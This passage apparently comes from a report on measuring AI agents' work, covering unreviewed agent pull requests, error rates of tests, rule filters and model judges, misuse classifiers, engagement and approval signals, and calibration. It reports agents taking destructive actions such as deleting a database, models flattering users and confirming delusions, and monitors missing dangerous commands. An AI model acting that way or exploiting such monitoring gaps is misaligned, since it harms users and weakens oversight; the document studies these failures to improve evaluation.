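An agent's work can be sent back only if someone looks at it, and often nobody does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Only 16 percent had a review involving a human. Humans' pull requests often go unreviewed too. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, 29 percent of agents' pull requests and 35 percent of humans' had no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merges about a third of its agents' pull requests without human review, and a slightly smaller share of its human ones.

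Suppose two projects each receive 100 changes from the same agent, and 20 of each project's changes contain a serious fault. In the first project, a colleague reviews every change and catches 15 of the faults, which the agent then fixes. The second project merges everything automatically.

| | Reviewed project | Unreviewed project |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes submitted | 20 | 20 |
| Changes sent back | 15 | 0 |
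| Faulty changes merged | 5 | 20 |
| Average p under SWARM's default weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The scores assume full progress and an engagement of 0.2 throughout, with one rework and one rejection for each change sent back. The unreviewed project scores slightly higher, even though it merges four times as many faults. Its code survival is 100 percent because nobody removed anything.

In real sessions, too, users may keep more of the agent's code even when the commits contain more security problems. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code with sessions in which the user wrote a larger share. Users kept 69.9 percent of the agent's code in the first group and 62.6 percent in the second, but an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group's commits and 0.15 in the second's. The researchers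 caution that users in the first group may have kept more code because they scrutinized it less. The comparison doesn't prove that a lack of review caused the problems, because the groups may have been building different kinds of software and scanners raise false alarms. Still, ranking the groups by the share of code kept would favor the one with about three times as many security findings per line.

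Recording unchecked work separately, as suggested for SWARM's idle agents, would work here too. The reviewed project would then have 15 changes sent back out of 100 reviewed, and the unreviewed project would have none out of zero, which is no evidence of quality. Getting some evidence would take little work. If a reviewer as good as the first project's checked 20 randomly chosen changes from the unreviewed project, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one serious fault.

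## Verifier rejections and tool-misuse flags

A review of 20 random changes is informative because the reviewer knows how many changes they checked. A rejection count usually comes without that figure. It depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much of its work a verifier checks, how strict the verifier is, and how often the agent resubmits:

expected rejections = checks × (error rate × detection rate + correct rate × false-alarm rate)

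The detection rate (recall) is the share of faulty changes the verifier rejects, and the false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of correct changes it rejects. Suppose two agents each submit 400 changes, and the same verifier rejects 80 percent of faulty changes and 5 percent of correct ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 60% |
| Changes checked | 400 | 100 |
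| Faulty changes rejected | 32 | 48 |
| Correct changes rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Total rejections | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty changes that get through | 8 | 192 |

SWARM's formula would lower both agents' raw scores by the same amount. Dividing rejections by the number of checks distinguishes the agents, giving rejection rates of 12.5 and 50 percent, but these rates still depend on how strict the verifier is.

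Each resubmission adds another check and another chance of rejection. If agent B gives up after one rejection, it averages 0.5 rejections per checked change. If it resubmits until the verifier accepts, with the same odds each time, it averages one. Resubmitting also lets more faults through. A model judge that misses 20 percent of faults at random has a 49 percent chance of accepting the same faulty output within three tries, while a fixed test would reject it every time. Some systems limit the attempts. Anthropic's coding agent stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

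### Typical errors of tests, rules, models and people

| Verifier | Good work it tends to reject | Bad work it tends to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Valid solutions that differ from the one the test's author had in mind | Faults that no test covers |
| Fixed rules | Harmless actions that match a forbidden pattern | Harmful actions in a form the rules don't list |
| Model judges | Unusual habits, and work to which a rule doesn't apply | Plausible failures, and problems that span several messages |
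| People | Work they would have done differently | Dangerous requests that follow many routine ones |

Tests can often be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features missing from the task description. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so valid solutions that used another name failed.

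OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the share of flawed tasks is lower in the whole benchmark than in its sample. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. METR found a lower rate, one issue in 27, but its sample is too small to rule out a rate of 16 percent.

Fixed rules are predictable, but they can check an action's form more easily than its effect. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which can do almost anything.

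People notice things that no rule covers, but only if they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support making the classifier the default.

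Real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. If they catch dangerous requests as rarely as the testers did, anywhere from zero to 22 percent of requests could be dangerous. Most requests are probably routine, but the rejection rate doesn't show that. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they read what they are approving.

### How often model judges are wrong

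Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had models judge patches from 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared the verdicts with the test results. The table gives the median across agents.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Successful patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would reject 26 of 100 patches from an agent that fails 10 percent of its tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash would reject the same number from an agent that fails 66 percent.

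A judge's error rates also vary with the agent. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2 percent of one agent's failed patches and 69 percent of another's. After allowing for differences between tasks, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. As agents improve, rejections would therefore fall faster than their errors.

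The judges may have been right to accept some of these failed patches, because Li measured leniency against the same tests that OpenAI audited. The best agent failed 56 of the 250 tasks. If 16 percent of the tasks have flawed tests, a good patch could fail on about 40 of them. Flawed tests would also help explain why the judges accepted failed patches much more often on tasks that no other agent had solved. Li acknowledges that test errors could contribute, and a human review of the patches is still pending.

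However, the same pattern appears in AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs. All 15 of its automatic evaluators accepted a larger share of failed runs from the strongest agent than from the others, although four agents are too few to establish a trend. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7 and 17.9 percent of failed runs, depending on the agent.

An operator who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from rejections to errors:

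error rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This correction requires error rates measured on the agent being evaluated. When Li took them from each agent's previous version, the correction raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against applying a judge's error rates from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample.

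Sometimes a judge records a problem but no rejection follows. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a coffee brand's ordering agent in generated test conversations. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic gate rejected nothing. In a set of 220, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 conversations, and 114 of the notes concerned order confirmations or the cart. The judge's scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under "brand voice".

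In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge also classified this under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. There were zero rejections because of how the developers had connected the gate, and no statistical correction can recover an error rate from that count.

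Judges do better on small, concrete questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge decided whether agents had reached individual subgoals, and its agreement with a human had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ambiguous cases counted as agreement, which inflates these figures.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Two people who labelled errors in agent trajectories for *AlphaDiana* (2026) agreed 86.8 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.47, because people who rarely mark errors often agree by chance. A model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

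### Disagreement about whether a rule applies

A verifier that checks work against written rules has to determine whether each rule applies before it can find a violation. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that marks each rule as satisfied, violated or not applicable. To check the labels in one of the paper's benchmarks, three authors independently judged 75 items based on EU and US regulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had drafted the labels, which differed from the three authors' most common answer on 18 items. In 12 of the 18, Claude had marked a violation where a person thought the rule did not apply.

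A privacy rule, for example, may require a notice only when a company collects personal data. If the agent collected none, one verifier may still record the missing notice as a violation while another does not. Across these 75 items, that choice alone would add or remove up to 12 rejections.

The annotators then learned when each rule applies and relabelled 35 contested items. Disagreements with the model fell to nine of the 75, so clearer rules resolved much of the dispute. In a separate check of 75 items from the verifier's training data, a different model made the opposite mistake. It marked a rule as not applicable in 14 of 18 disagreements, and people saw a violation in 11 of those cases.

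On 50 real calls in which an assistant verified insurance benefits, the 4-billion-parameter versions of the verifier also passed 19 to 26 percent of violations, usually with high confidence. An operator who sent only the uncertain verdicts to a person would catch few of these missed violations.

### Why agreement among similar judges is weak evidence

Operators may respond to unreliable judges by using several and trusting a unanimous verdict. Suppose three judges each miss 200 of 1,000 harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action only about 8 times. But if 100 of the actions involve something none of the judges recognises, and each judge misses another 100 of the remaining 900 at random, all three miss about 101 of the same actions, although each judge still misses 200.

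The correlation between any two judges' errors in this example is 0.44. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

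effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

These questions are simpler than judging an agent's work. People also disagree on some of them, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the shared error.

Using a verifier from a different vendor does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two kinds of judge model. Verifiers can inherit errors through training. One that Pitis and colleagues trained on another model's labels repeated all nine of that model's confirmed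 mistakes.

A panel can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. An operator would usually gain more from a check that uses different evidence, such as a comparison of column names in the database migration.

### Checking depends on trust

How often agents check each other's work depends on how much they trust each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a game in which four agents each hold one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. Three agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when it fails. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

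| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always reliable | Partner failed in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 percent when the partner was reliable. If GPT-5.1 cut its checks this much in deployment, its partners would receive 85 percent fewer rejections at the same error rate. Chen reports that after a partner fails early, models keep checking it much more than they check a reliable partner, but the table shows no such effect for Sonnet.

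Failures also change whom the agents check. After a partner failed, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at that partner, up from 7 percent without memory. Opus spread its extra checks across the team, so agents that had never failed would also get more false alarms. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but only 24 percent when the two failures were further apart.

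The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable partner, so the exact figures may not carry over to real work. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived least often, because the game eliminates a random agent whenever nobody submits a password. Operators can account for changes in trust by logging every check, including those the work passes.

### Misuse flags

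A rejection usually concerns a result, whereas a misuse flag marks an action, such as deleting shared data or sending a password outside the company. Even so, SWARM's formula subtracts slightly less from the raw score for a first flag (0.10) than for a first rejection (0.12).

Claude Code's classifier has more than twenty default rules against acts such as destroying data, disabling security logs, running untrusted code and bypassing review. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower reasoning step reviews the ones it flags.

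The filter alone wrongly flagged about 850 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (8.5 percent). Adding the second step reduced this to about 40 (0.4 percent). The drop came entirely from the change in strictness, since the agents' behaviour was identical. The second step also raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate in a test with ambiguous requests. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one in six of the flags that remain after the second step is correct.

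In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

A flag that blocks an action also prevents the damage, so an agent with many flags may have done little harm. Operators should record whether each flagged action went ahead. An agent may also have no flags only because the checks were off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A written rule doesn't produce a flag unless something enforces it. Pitis and colleagues note that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had explicit instructions against destructive operations.

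Permitted actions can still cause severe harm. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had selected for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. Harmful actions got through under both arrangements, but the gap doesn't prove that the classifier is safer, because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

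The database migration would probably raise no flag. Claude Code doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier, so the agent could write its script unchecked. The classifier would see the command that runs the script, but it doesn't read tool results, so it would have no list of the old table's columns to compare with the new table's. The engineer had asked for the migration and the shutdown, and no rule prohibits leaving out a column.

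## Engagement and user approval

The engineer's thank-you slightly raises the database migration's score. The 300 customers whose addresses leaked never dealt with the agent, so their reactions could not lower the score.

Engagement signals record how much someone uses an agent: whether they return, how long a session lasts, whether they reply and when they leave. Approval signals record what they think of it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback. Corrections, rephrased requests and thanks are implicit feedback, because the operator has to infer an opinion from something the user wrote for another purpose. Aiersilan and Savitt leave open which of these signals should count as engagement. Almost all of them can indicate either a good or a bad interaction.

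| Signal | If the agent did well | If the agent did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The user returns | The last job was useful | The last answer was wrong, or the user has become dependent on the agent |
| A long session | A big job is going well | The agent keeps failing |
| A reply | The answer was worth pursuing | The answer was incomplete or provocative |
| The user leaves | The job is done | The user has given up |
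| Thumbs up, thanks | The result is good | The result is flattering, or its fault has not come to light |
| Thumbs down | The agent rightly refused a request | The answer was wrong |
| A correction | The user has changed their mind | The agent made a mistake |

Suppose 1,000 customers each have one billing problem and keep returning until an agent solves it. An agent that solves 90 percent of problems in each round of conversations will have about 1,110 conversations, and an agent that solves half will have about 2,000. The worse agent would look 80 percent more popular by conversation count. If customers instead gave up after one attempt, both agents would have 1,000 conversations, and the count would not distinguish them. An operator can learn more by recording whether a returning customer brings a new problem or the same one.

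### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Dependence is harder to recognise than an unsolved billing problem because the user may be happy with it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence and related problems in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's assistant.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. The rates of severe disempowerment potential below come from Anthropic's summary of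 the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

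Mild cases of each form were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. At a severe rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

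To see what users thought of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They also looked for signs that potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
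|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three forms | Above average |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of a value judgement that was not the user's own | Well below average |
| Signs of an action against the user's values | Well below average |

The method partly explains the drop in the last two rows. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a user who writes that is already complaining. The result for value judgements may also rest on few cases, since the researchers detected none in the 1.5 million conversations.

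In the second row, some users who came to believe in conspiracies against them lost money or damaged relationships, and most kept their beliefs. Those who did had no reason to rate the conversation poorly, because they thought the assistant had told them the truth. Approval fell when users recognised that something had gone wrong, so it can miss this harm, which consists in users not recognising the problem.

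The study is limited because it mostly measures potential for harm, and someone who relies on an assistant's judgement may be well served by it, as patients often are by a doctor's. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 percent of its grades fell within one level of a human's. However, a difference of one level can determine whether a conversation counted in the approval analysis, which included "moderate" conversations but left out "mild" ones.

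Users who click thumbs up or down are also self-selected, and they rate the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A lonely person who enjoys the company might approve of either answer. The study is therefore good evidence that high approval doesn't rule out this kind of harm, but weaker evidence that the potentially harmful behaviour caused the approval.

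Companies also train preference models to predict which responses people would prefer, and they use these models to help train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

### Finding feedback in what users write

Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so operators also look for feedback in the conversation. How much they find depends on what they count as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, which records people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes many people testing and comparing chatbots. The labels cover praise and four kinds of negative feedback: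 rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for information missing from the answer.

By this definition, 30 of 34 second messages in the WildChat sample contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of this feedback was negative. By contrast, when Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat in *WILDREWARD*, it labelled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive.

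The difference in definitions explains only part of this gap. In a sample that Peng and colleagues checked by hand, about 86 percent of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Even if all the other neutral messages counted as feedback, the total would be only about 30 percent. The rest of the gap must come from which conversations each team sampled, or from how they distinguished a rephrased request from a new one. An operator can therefore compare two agents' feedback rates only if both were measured with the same method.

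The two teams also interpret some feedback differently. A user who asks for more detail may count as dissatisfied in Liu and colleagues' scheme, because the first answer left something out, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. Either interpretation can be right, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the message alone.

Automatic detection adds further errors. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whole conversations and asked it to label each user message after the first. It was right 55 percent of the time when sorting messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. On the simpler question of whether a message contained any feedback, it was right 42 percent of the time, less often than if it had labelled every message as feedback. It found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the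 messages it flagged contained some. The two accuracy figures probably come from separate runs, since any message sorted correctly into the three categories would also count as correct on the simpler question.

Larger models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found most of its positive and negative labels correct in a manual check.

Even a correctly detected reaction can reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic, by an automatic measure, than requests in general. In examples they read, users praised the model for answering improper requests. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users gave praise to encourage the model to go further. Such praise is weak evidence of the answer's quality.

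Users also complain when a model correctly refuses. Peng and colleagues found and relabelled 572 such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000 responses, or 0.3 percent. They used the dataset to train a reward model, which scores responses for another model to learn from. They then tested how often it preferred the right one of two responses.

| Test | Complaints relabelled | Complaints left as they were |
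|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Relabelling 0.3 percent of the data raised accuracy on sensitive requests by 62 points, the gain Peng and colleagues emphasise, but lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 25 points. The reward model favoured answers too readily when trained on the raw complaints, and refusals too readily when trained on the relabelled ones. An operator who discarded complaints about refusals would risk the same bias towards refusals, because some of those complaints are justified.

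### Selecting for replies

An ambiguous signal is a bigger problem when an agent's behaviour depends on it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on BlenderBot, an early social chatbot from Meta. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million of its past messages to predict how a user would react, for example whether the user would reply at all or would write a long or joyful reply. The chatbot then drafted 20 messages at each turn, and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted score.

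The last column below is the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred the selected message, minus the share in which they preferred the ordinary chatbot's.

| Selected for | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead in human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | n/a |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12 points |
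| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

Selecting for any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17.0 to 24.5 percent, with no gain in preference. The researchers suggest that provoked users are more likely to answer. Selecting for joy and length together halved the share to 8.5 percent. The table's percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests that each row covers about 200 messages. If so, the rise could be due to chance, while the fall is harder to attribute to chance.

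Judges preferred the messages selected for long replies by the widest margin, although these messages were unfriendly more often than the ordinary chatbot's. Approval and friendliness can thus move in opposite directions even in small talk. For avoiding quarrels, a user's joy is a better signal than the mere fact that they replied, but it would be poor at screening out flattery, which also makes people happy.

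### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

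The ratings were probably only one cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and says each change may have contributed. The episode therefore can't show how much sycophancy the ratings alone would have produced.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user approval can fail as a safety check. Before the release, results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the release was complete. It later called the decision to launch a mistake. The company had relied on user approval both to help train the model and to judge the result,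 and if users reward flattery, that check will tend to pass a flattering model.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but it would do less for the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted false beliefs and remained satisfied.

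### How much flattery users want

Experiments on flattering models seem to contradict each other because they compared different things. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Participants given the sycophantic version rated its responses 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again, but they were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total.

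The size of the preference is hard to interpret because the other version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment compared flattery with criticism, so people might have liked balanced advice as much as flattery. It is also unclear how often the flattery did harm, since some participants may have owed nobody an apology. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues used written conflicts in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and flattery also reduced willingness to make amends, by 28 percent.

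In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including an unmodified one. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the unmodified model and 9 percent for the most sycophantic version.

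Participants nevertheless gave the accurate version the lowest ratings. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. They rated the unmodified model and the most sycophantic version about equally. An operator who went by these ratings would have dropped the most accurate version and seen little reason to prefer either of the other two. Session length would not have helped either, since every version averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges.

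Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and that the accurate version's tone may have put people off more than its disagreement did. If tone was the cause, a more tactful version might be both accurate and popular. In a second experiment, 198 other participants revised emails with the models' feedback, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

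More flattery than usual can reduce approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest or share money. Some decided alone, some first consulted an ordinary model, and some first consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also reports that perceived quality rose as responses went from critical to affirmative, then fell once they became sycophantic.

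These results are consistent with user ratings that rise as a model becomes more agreeable, level off near the behaviour of current models and then fall. If so, a low rating could mean that an agent was either too blunt or too flattering, and two agents with the same rating could be on opposite sides of the peak.

Sycophancy also does not always cause harm. The ordinary model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured whatever the participant was already inclined to do, yet consulting it modestly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. It supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and participants may have learned to discount the flattery.

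### When users' reactions are informative

Users' reactions carry information about quality, even though approval is a poor guide to hidden harm. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model only on filtered user feedback. It scored 65.6 percent on a benchmark of factual correctness, against 64.4 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger. Its lead was wider on a test designed to catch models that favour style over substance, at 69.7 against 62.8 percent. On a general benchmark it did worse, scoring 86.0 percent against 95.1 percent for the best rival. The first two results suggest that user feedback reflects more than how pleasant an answer is.

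Complaints are often more useful than praise because they tend to be specific. In writing about the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still said that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." Among the user reactions Wang and colleagues studied, requests to remove or revert code had the clearest link to poor outcomes.

An operator can also use a complaint to locate a fault, without converting it into a score penalty. TRACE, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, compares what the user expected with what the agent produced, then works backwards through the trajectory to find the step that caused the difference. A second agent checks the suspected source, such as an outdated instruction file, before proposing a repair to a human. On 60 artificial trajectories with known faults, TRACE identified the responsible step in 72.7 percent. Every trajectory included a dissatisfied user, so the test did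 not measure how well the system finds faults that nobody complains about.

Approval deserves the most weight when users can check the result themselves. Someone who asks for a label on a chart can see whether it is there, so a thumbs-up is close to a direct measurement of the result. A developer can judge a bug fix after running the program, so a rating given the next day is more reliable than one given when the agent finishes. However, the engineer in the database migration would probably have given the same thanks if asked again a week later, because they had no reason to compare the tables and did not bear the consequences.

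### When the counterparty is another agent

SWARM assigns its agents a level of engagement with each other, but an operator of real agents has to find something to measure. Suppose the grocery company has a managing agent that assigns database jobs to specialist agents. The company's records include how often the managing agent calls each specialist, how many messages they exchange and how each exchange ends.

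When one agent manages another, the records of their exchanges look like those left by human users but often have different causes. The managing agent replies because its harness calls the model after every message, so a reply is no sign of interest. An exchange may end because it reaches a step limit or the service goes down. Two agents that misunderstand each other can continue until the budget runs out, which would look like high engagement in a message count. Thanks are also weak evidence, because language models learn polite phrases from human text and may write them whatever the result.

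Repeat business is more informative if the managing agent has a real choice. If the company's configuration sends every migration to the same specialist, the number of calls reflects the configuration. If the managing agent can choose among several similarly priced specialists and has a record of how earlier jobs turned out, its choice reflects a judgement about their work. That judgement is only as reliable as the record, which may consist of the specialists' own reports of success.

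Trust can also raise the score twice, once by avoiding a rejection and once by increasing engagement. In Chen's password game, most models checked a partner's work less often after the partner had proved reliable. Suppose a specialist completes a job with a flaw, and the managing agent finds the flaw and sends the job back, with no change in engagement. If the rejection isn't also counted as rework, the job scores 0.80 under SWARM's default weights. If a more trusting managing agent skipped the check and showed an engagement of 0.5, perhaps because it sent the specialist more work, the same flawed job would score 0.86.

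Agents can also collaborate closely at someone else's expense. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged so many messages that most engagement measures would rate their collaboration as exceptionally productive. For pairs of agents, an operator could instead record whether the counterparty used the result unchanged after an independent check, and whether it chose the same agent again when it had an alternative. If the operator can record neither, setting engagement to zero is safer than counting messages.

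## Turning signals into a probability of harm

The sigmoid in SWARM's formula converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so being in that range does not make the output an accurate probability. The formula uses no information about how often interactions with a given score turned out well. It assigns a raw score of 0 a probability of 0.5 whether half of all interactions cause harm or only one in a thousand does. An operator can find the correct probability for that score only by looking at outcomes.

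### Calibrating a score

Calibration starts with a random sample of interactions that somebody has investigated. The operator uses part of the sample to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities, and the rest to check it.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes two common mappings. One, Platt scaling, uses the curve p = 1 / (1 + e^(A·s + B)), where s is the raw score, with A and B fitted to make the recorded outcomes most likely. SWARM uses the same curve, but Aiersilan and Savitt chose A = −2 and B = 0 by judgement.

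Isotonic regression assumes only that a better score never means a higher rate of harm. It sorts cases by score and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. For example, if three groups of equal size, ordered from worst score to best, have harm rates of 4, 1 and 2 percent, the last two merge and both get a rate of 1.5 percent. The method can fit a curve of almost any shape that follows the rule, but this flexibility makes it more likely to overfit small samples.

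Suppose the hosting company from the earlier example investigates 10,000 random migrations, fits Platt scaling on half of them and gets this mapping from the raw score v:

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.17 + 2.5v))

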